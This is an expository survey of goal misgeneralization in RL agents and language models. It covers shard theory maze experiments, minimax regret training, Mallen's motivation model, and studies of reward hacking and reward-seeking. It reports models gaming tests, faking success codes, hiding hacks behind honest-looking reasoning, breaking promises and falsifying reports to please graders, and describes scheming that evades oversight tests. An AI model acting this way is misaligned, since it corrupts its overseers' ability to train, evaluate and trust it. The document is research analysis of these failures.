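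The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A simple statistical model using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". An agent looking for the shortest route would have no reason to use the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. But leaving that distance out lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, so its influence may be small.

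About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, which are 16 by 16 grids of values that correspond to places in the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those 11 with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

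In the retargeting experiment, Mini and colleagues raised one of the layer's 32,768 values and left the rest of the network alone. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner, and the agent could not be steered to some places. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

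The researchers could also influence the two tendencies separately. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change while the agent was choosing its moves made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once had both effects. But adding the cheese pattern did very little to increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner pattern did very little to make the agent avoid the corner.

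These results fit shard theory's picture of several context-dependent influences. They also show that the network, like the bird classifiers, represents the target but doesn't always act on it. Both tendencies probably formed because each was useful in training. Going to the corner got the agent close to the cheese, and tracking the cheese got it across the last few squares. Tracking was of little use to the networks trained with the cheese always in the corner square or within a two-by-two region, and those networks did not go after cheese outside the corner at all.

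The experiment does not show that the network plans, or that it has two distinct goals in any strong sense. A single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner would produce much the same statistics. Mini and colleagues found no set of channels for the corner like the set they found for the cheese. They also studied the networks only after training, so we can't tell from their results which tendency came first.

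### Is this just ambiguous data?

An obvious objection to the CoinRun result is that the agent made no mistake by running right. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, and the designers never told the agent which they meant. On this view, the test shows that the training data were ambiguous and reveals nothing special about proxies.

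Langosco and colleagues largely accept this description. They say their CoinRun and maze tasks are underspecified, and that misgeneralization is unavoidable there if the training method's biases don't match what the designers want. Shah and colleagues likewise say their framework does not predict which goal an agent will learn. They add that many of their examples are little evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed those examples to display it.

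The usual explanation is that the training process determines which goal the agent learns, as it did with the bracket strings, so it is useful to know which goals training tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues got the same proxies with different random seeds. They expect agents to tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the target or that let them succeed more often. Collecting keys, for example, brings success more often than opening chests.

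Some of the preferences agents show between proxies are accidents of training. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both colour and shape had identified the goal in training, and neither caused the reward. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found that the agents were detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image. Which channel they used was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

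Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regularity. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them first on one object and then on a second. They then had every agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted a single score to each object, and for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This time shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and when a feature appeared in both stages, it hindered agents from learning the new feature paired with it.

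A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. In it, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, all features are equally easy to learn, and training raises the values of the goal's features equally until the goal is worth 1.

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
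| Trained on a red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage starts, the agent already values the red ring at 0.5 because it is red. Only the other half is left to learn, so "ring" ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, which is gradient starvation between stages of training. "Cross" keeps its value because the second stage contains no crosses. The agent now values a red cross at 1.25 and would still choose it over the red ring, the object it was last trained to reach.

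Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. They also trained each agent with just one random seed. The old preferences carried no penalty in the second stage, so this is evidence that uncorrected preferences persist, which isn't enough to establish the hypothesis about early heuristics.

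### When the training levels do contain counterexamples

The objection is much weaker if the agent follows the proxy even when its training includes levels where the proxy and the target lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three maze games by varying the share of such levels. The cheese was usually in a corner in one game and usually on a dish in another, and the third game was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the levels were of this kind. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent it.

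These agents did make errors in training, so the data were not strictly ambiguous, but the errors were rare enough that they barely reduced the agents' reward. In CoinRun, no more than 2% of the training data had to distinguish the proxy from the reward, so the share required evidently depends on the game.

If counterexamples are common, the agent can learn the proxy first and then drop it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a simplified corner game without inner walls. In the run it illustrates, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left corner, but went through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went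 straight to the cheese.

The game is small enough to calculate the agent's regret exactly, meaning the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. Regret stayed level for long stretches and dropped suddenly at each change of behaviour. Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealised learner that, after *n* episodes, favours the policy with the lowest value of

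*nG* + *C* log *n*

where *G* is the policy's regret and *C* measures its complexity. A simple policy with regret *G*₁ and complexity *C*₁ gives way to a better but more complex one when

*n* / log *n* > (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*G*₁ − *G*₂)

If counterexamples become ten times rarer, the simple policy's extra regret shrinks about tenfold. The switch then takes more than ten times as many episodes, provided the complexities stay the same. The crossing-time formula for classifiers also gives a later switch when counterexamples are rarer, although it comes from very different assumptions. As the theory predicts, the researchers' estimate of complexity rose at each change. But their proof covers the idealised learner, and how closely gradient descent follows it is an open question.

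### Training on the worst levels

The simplest remedy is to vary the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with varied coin positions, the problem went away. Knowing what to vary is difficult, since other proxies may be much harder to think of than running to the right.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the proxy. If rewards are scaled so that the return from any level is between 0 and 1, and λ is again the share of counterexamples, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere but is otherwise perfect loses at most λ on average. At λ = 0.01, this agent loses at most one percent of the available return, even though it ignores the target completely. Training that only gets within ε of the best average return can therefore produce this agent if λ is no larger than ε.

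Minimax regret training looks at the worst level instead of the average. It tries to minimise

max over levels of (best possible return − agent's return)

A proxy-following agent that gets no reward on the counterexamples can now have a regret as high as 1, however rare they are. An agent that plays every level optimally has a regret of 0, so any agent within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on each level, and at most ε on any mixture of those levels it meets later.

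In practice, the method keeps a store of levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short and trains on them more often. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of levels were counterexamples, while ordinary training failed. When the researchers supplied the exact best score for each level, the advanced version worked in all three games at every non-zero share of counterexamples they tried, down to 0.001%.

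Without the exact scores, the method must estimate the best possible return from the agent's highest return so far. In the keys game, agents rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests. The method therefore underestimated how far they fell short of the best possible return, and the advanced version did worse than ordinary training. The keys are the only proxy of the three that is upstream by the rules of the game, but the failure came from the estimates, so it doesn't show that upstream proxies are harder to remove in general.

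The method also needs a supply of levels that includes some counterexamples, or a way to create them by editing levels, and the reward has to be correct in those levels. Both requirements are easy to meet in a maze game but much harder to meet when people score an agent's work, because the unusual cases that would separate the proxy from the target may also be the ones people are most likely to score wrongly.

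## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The game-playing agents started with random parameters, so they had to learn to recognise a coin or a key while learning how to respond to it. A language model starts reinforcement learning after long training to predict text. That text contains many instructions, promises, software tests and arguments about cheating, so the model probably represents honesty, and what a user is asking for, before it receives its first reward.

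*Value Formation* begins with an agent that has no node for the training target. A language model may already have one, in which case training could connect behaviour to it directly. This is the most serious objection to applying the argument to language models.

### What pretraining supplies

Alex Turner accepts part of the objection. He once argued that an agent was unlikely to make reward its main goal, because training would shape its motives long before it learned what reward was. He has dropped that argument for language models because they learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about it from the start. Pretraining therefore gives a model a representation of the target, but also of alternatives it could learn to pursue, such as the reward, the grader and the tests.

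A network can represent something without acting on it, as the bird classifiers did when they represented the bird but followed the background. In language models, some of the evidence for this comes from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by rewriting the tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists how often this happened under different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences may be noise, but a model that acted on these requests would have had a rate near zero under all three.

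In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, two models with public parameters, on coding tasks that the models could hack. Partway through, they added prompts that forbade hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking fell for a while and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts the researchers read. The temporary fall suggests that the models understood the instruction. Further training then weakened its effect on their behavior, because ignoring it earned reward.

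There is also evidence that a model's starting point strongly affects what it learns. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to train models to hack using reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it learns.

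If so, persistence can help the designers. Suppose that after pretraining and instruction tuning, a model mostly does what people ask, and this already earns most of the reward. Gradient starvation could then preserve the habit of following instructions, as it can preserve a proxy rule in an image classifier. This effect is weakest on tasks where some alternative earns noticeably more reward than following instructions.

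In the *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra describes evidence that would persuade her that training fails to use what a model already knows. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognising red. They would then reward it for approaching red objects and correctly predict in advance that it will approach purple ones instead. She would want many such successes across different domains. Like Christiano, she puts the burden of proof on whoever expects training to miss a strategy that would earn more reward.

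### Mallen's behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model describes which motives training would keep, but not the order in which they form. It analyzes a network's cognitive patterns, where a pattern is any computation inside the network that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. Mallen calls everything else that affects how likely a pattern is, including pretraining, the implicit prior.

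His main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the answer. The causal graph is roughly as follows.

- Code → tests passed → reward
- Answer → reward-model score → reward
- Reward → influence on behaviour in deployment → long-term consequences

A *motivation* in this model is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about a particular node in the graph. A reward-seeker aims at reward, which is very close to the point of selection. A schemer aims at something beyond that point, such as having power years later, and seeks reward because it must survive training to get there. A kludge is a set of motivations aimed at nodes further upstream of reward, such as passing the tests and scoring well with the reward model. Each motivation may be active only in certain contexts. The intended motivation,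 roughly "do what the user asked", usually leads to reward but does not define it.

To see how selection affects them, suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, one of the tests is wrong, and the reward model gives up to ten points.

| Motivation | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: write correct code and report the bad test | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Kludge: pass every test and sound impressive | 10 | 9 | 19 |
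| Reward-seeker | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Schemer | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The intended motivation earns three points less reward than each of the other three motivations, so training selects against it. The other three earn equal reward, so training does not favor any of them over the others. If the designers fixed the bad test and the reward model, all four could earn the same reward.

Training strengthens some motivations only because their targets share a cause with reward. For example, a model might learn to seek a high reward figure in the log files, which has no effect on training. If its best way of raising that figure is to pass the tests, it also raises the real reward, and training strengthens the motivation. If it learns to edit the log, it can raise the figure without earning reward, so training stops strengthening the motivation. Whether this kind of proxy survives therefore depends on what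 the model is able to do.

### For and against kludges

A kludge is the closest equivalent in Mallen's model to the bag of heuristics, though its parts may include motivations as well as fixed rules. Training may favour a kludge because a rule such as "make the tests pass" is quick to apply, whereas a reward-seeker has to work out how the current task will be scored. Rules for particular contexts can also be more reliable, especially in a model that understands its situation poorly. Developers may also use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motivation for each could earn nearly all the available reward.

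One argument against kludges is simplicity, since a single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters than a long list of narrow goals. Mallen's other argument is that training on new tasks favours general motivations. When a model has no ready-made motivation for a task but knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever led it to act on that knowledge. A general motivation can be strengthened this way on every task, but a narrow one only on its own. He compares this to language modelling, where each text teaches a network a little about that text and a little about language, and what it learns about language accumulates.

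The same argument favours schemers, and there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that training would produce schemers rather than reward-seekers. A schemer needs extra computation amounting to "seek reward only while this serves the long-term goal". If seeking reward always serves that goal in training, the circuitry for the exception is never used and may decay, leaving a plain reward-seeker. The essay also widens the category of reward-seekers to include models that care about being deployed rather than about their current score. Such a model would give up reward when a high score looked likely to get it replaced.

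Mallen doesn't expect training to find exactly the motivation that earns the most reward, because developers do not optimise behaviour to the limit. Intended motivations could therefore survive, with a small kludge making up the lost reward. He also grants that motivations may depend on the path training takes. For example, a model that is caught and penalised for an early hack may never try the subtler version that would have been rewarded. Mallen concedes that his model is of little help if such path dependence is common. This limitation matters here because the hypothesis about early heuristics is a claim about such a path.

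In a 2026 clarification, he identified reflection as a larger omission from the model. Reflection is the process by which an AI system thinks about and revises its own motives, and he thinks it might turn out to be the main cause of motives in advanced systems. He also expects motives to change during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with one another, much as culture has changed the motives that evolution gave humans.

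In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes how reflection might make a model's motives more dangerous. Early on, they could be "a tangled mess of local heuristics" that work well enough for much of training. If the model later tries to work out what its goals are, it may settle on one coherent long-term goal. This resembles Ruthenis's value compilation, but Carlsmith is more doubtful, because many people never systematise their values and reflective people often still choose short-term aims.

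Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent could produce a schemer without any reflection. Each small change would have to improve the reward. Slightly lengthening a model's time horizon may not do that, because a slightly more patient model still has no reason to scheme. He points out that if a man wants to spend time with his family, no tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him care mainly about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't treat this argument as decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with billions of dimensions.

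### When a general rule beats local ones

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of this competition, sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it does not. The expected reward is

R = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

where *p* is the probability of reasoning about reward, *s* is the average reward when it does, and *l*, the local skill, is the average reward when it relies on habits specific to that task.

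If *p* = sigmoid(*z*), gradient ascent on R changes *z* at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)

Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while *s* is greater than *l*, and does so very slowly while *p* is small. Meanwhile, the local skill improves with practice. On a single task, *l* may catch up with *s* before reward-seeking becomes common, and the pressure towards reward-seeking then disappears.

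If a share *c* of each update carries over to every other task, training on *N* tasks at once multiplies the speed of learning by 1 + (*N* − 1)*c*. With 100 tasks and invented values of *c*, the factor is 50.5 for the habit of thinking about reward (*c* = 0.5) and about 2 for local skills (*c* = 0.01). Training on many tasks thus speeds up the general habit far more than the local skills that compete with it. In the essay's simulations of cases like this, a model that starts with a rarer habit of thinking about reward needs more tasks before reward-seeking wins. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when the number of tasks and the habit's initial frequency are both on logarithmic scales.

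The result depends on the assumption that local skills hardly transfer between tasks. But some skills unrelated to reward-seeking, for example careful debugging, are useful in almost every coding task. If such skills transfer as well as thoughts about reward do, variety gives reward-seeking no special advantage. The model also assumes that an attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and that practice at one approach never improves the other. It uses no data from real training runs, and the essay proposes measuring its quantities in small models built for the purpose.

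Cotra reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. A model trained on a narrow set of tasks loses little by following simple heuristics, but one trained on a very varied set with many tricky cases does better by working out how to maximise reward in each case. This complicates Ruthenis's argument that varied training leads a network to stop relying on proxies. In the maze games, a reward-seeker would go to the cheese on every level where the cheese earned reward, so however varied the levels were, it would make no error for training to correct.

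### Reward hacking and what comes with it

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack could change a model's behaviour well beyond the hacked tasks. They told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts that resemble ordinary web text. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments in which the hacks worked. The resulting models also misbehaved on unrelated tests, where some sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users or pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

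One of these models sought reward hacks in coding contexts but behaved well in ordinary chat. Mallen cites it as an example of a motivation that depends on context. It is good evidence that a language model need not have the same goal in every context, but it doesn't show which set of behaviour formed first.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with four public models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their coding tasks allowed three hacks, including ending the program with a success code before any test had run. When the prompt contained descriptions of the hacks and an instruction not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most settings. When the hacks were described in about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did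 not.

Misalignment was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs where the model learned to hack from documents alone, the rate of bad behaviour, averaged over six tests, ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. In the worst run, the model behaved badly in 65% of cases on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on any other test. Some of the misalignment also had other causes. The documents raised the average for two of the models before any reinforcement learning. In the smaller Olmo model, bad behaviour also increased in a comparison run with the hacks disabled.

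The experiment with GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 used no synthetic documents, so the models had to discover the hacks themselves, and they found many. GPT-OSS at one point replaced the program that runs system commands with a dummy that always reports success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet both models still scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, about the same as before training.

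Hacking spread to new coding tasks, but unevenly. In one maze task, a model could have searched the file system and found the code that computed its reward. It rarely searched, but when it did, it exploited what it found. The researchers concluded that the models had learned specific tricks and a mild inclination to use them, because a strong general drive for reward should have produced gains wherever there was a score to exploit. However, almost all of the training tasks involved software, and longer or more varied training might have produced a different result.

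They also suggested that the Anthropic study found more because synthetic documents about reward hacking present hacking as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that learns to hack may then adopt the rest of the character too. Other differences between the studies, including the models used, could also explain the gap.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, relies on what the model associates with hacking. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so it is still following instructions when it hacks. This reduced misalignment in the Anthropic study, though later work found that it can leave unwanted behaviour that appears only in some contexts.

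### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Patchy misbehaviour might come from many separate motives, or from no motive at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is systematic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is its variance divided by its total error. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose answers vary but are right on average scores 1.

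Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer attempts were still more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

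In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. From these experiments, the researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

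Critics objected to drawing that conclusion from the measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* says that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies into a single number.

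A small calculation supports the first and third complaints. For software tasks, the measure uses whether the code passes each test. If a model passes a test with probability *q*, then

error = 1 − *q*, bias² = (1 − *q*)², variance = *q*(1 − *q*)

and the incoherence is simply *q*. A model that fails in one run out of ten counts as 90% incoherent on that test. The figure is the same whether the failures are random slips or the model deliberately takes a shortcut in a tenth of its runs.

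A low score also does not imply that a model has a single goal. The score compares repeated attempts at the same task, so a kludge that follows a different proxy on each task can still score low if it is consistent within each one. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind their tasks were sound. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, as in reward hacking, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

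### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to look for a single motive is to change one of the model's beliefs and observe how its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI collaborated on the study.

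They began with matters of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double. A second copy received the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

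The opposing preference is necessary because, in early trials without it, models inferred that other people wanted whatever the grader wanted, so a model trying to please the user would have looked like a reward-seeker. Training on documents, instead of stating the preference in the prompt, makes it harder for the model to recognize a test and adjust its behavior.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They trained 36 variants of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They tested the variants on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, though the increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The gaps between the other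 authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

They then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
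|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on whether it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

These results bear on both sides of the pretraining objection. Even the late checkpoint clearly represented promises and its developers' wishes, since it sometimes weighed them in its written reasoning before breaking a promise. But the grader's influence grew during training, which is not the order of events that the hypothesis about early heuristics proposes. If simple rules controlled the early checkpoint, training was replacing them with something more general, as Mallen's argument about new tasks predicts, but the replacement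 was a better proxy rather than the training target.

The evidence is limited to one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. For example, at the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. These models mostly showed the expected gaps, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

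Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for the GPT-OSS-120b model and from 2 to 15 for the Kimi K2.5 model. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models used, so the researchers infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

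That seems to conflict with the experiment in which models of the same two kinds learned only a collection of tricks, but the two findings are compatible if the tendency is broad within programming and weak outside it. Short Python problems are close to what the reward-hacking models were trained on, while searching a file system during a maze task is not. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A motive that refers to the grader but is active mainly when the model writes code would be one component of a kludge.

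### Telling the motives apart

Training scores can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions, and a model's written reasoning helps only a little. A sentence about getting a higher reward could express a real aim, be loose language for doing well, or imitate how people write about AI. The reasoning can also be false. When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for drifting from its starting behaviour, it learned to hack while describing an honest attempt at the problem.

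A model can hack without thinking about reward at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Apollo and OpenAI, 2026) notes that it might just have a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Counting hacks won't distinguish that habit from a drive to score well. Researchers can tell the two apart only in situations where they would lead the model to act differently.

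| Motivation | The model comes to believe that the grader wants something else | Developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act | A new task has an unfamiliar way of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Follows the grader | Accepts | Works out what earns the score |
| Schemer | Follows the grader while it expects oversight | Refuses, to avoid losing its chance of deployment | Scores well if that preserves its influence |
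| Kludge | Changes little, unless one of its rules refers to the grader | Depends on which rules apply | Falls back on rules from similar tasks |
| Intended motivation | Keeps to what the designers want | Refuses | Does what the designers asked |

These predictions are idealised, and a real model may show a mix of the behaviours in several rows. The first column describes the experiment on o3. The last column is close to what the maze task tested, and in that task the model usually behaved like a kludge.

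Mallen's "honest tests" are based on the middle column. For example, developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test works only if the model believes the offer, but the model has good reason to suspect that the developers will step in and train against whatever it does. A refusal is also ambiguous, because a schemer and a well-behaved model would both refuse.

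Evidence from inside the network could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to hack from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The behaviour therefore depends on that representation, but this does not show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

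Using any of these tests as a training signal would make it unreliable. If developers penalise a reward-seeker for accepting honest offers, it may learn to distrust such offers rather than stop seeking reward. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly selecting against visible reward-seekers could leave a model that cares about being deployed, and such a model would pass the test to get deployed.
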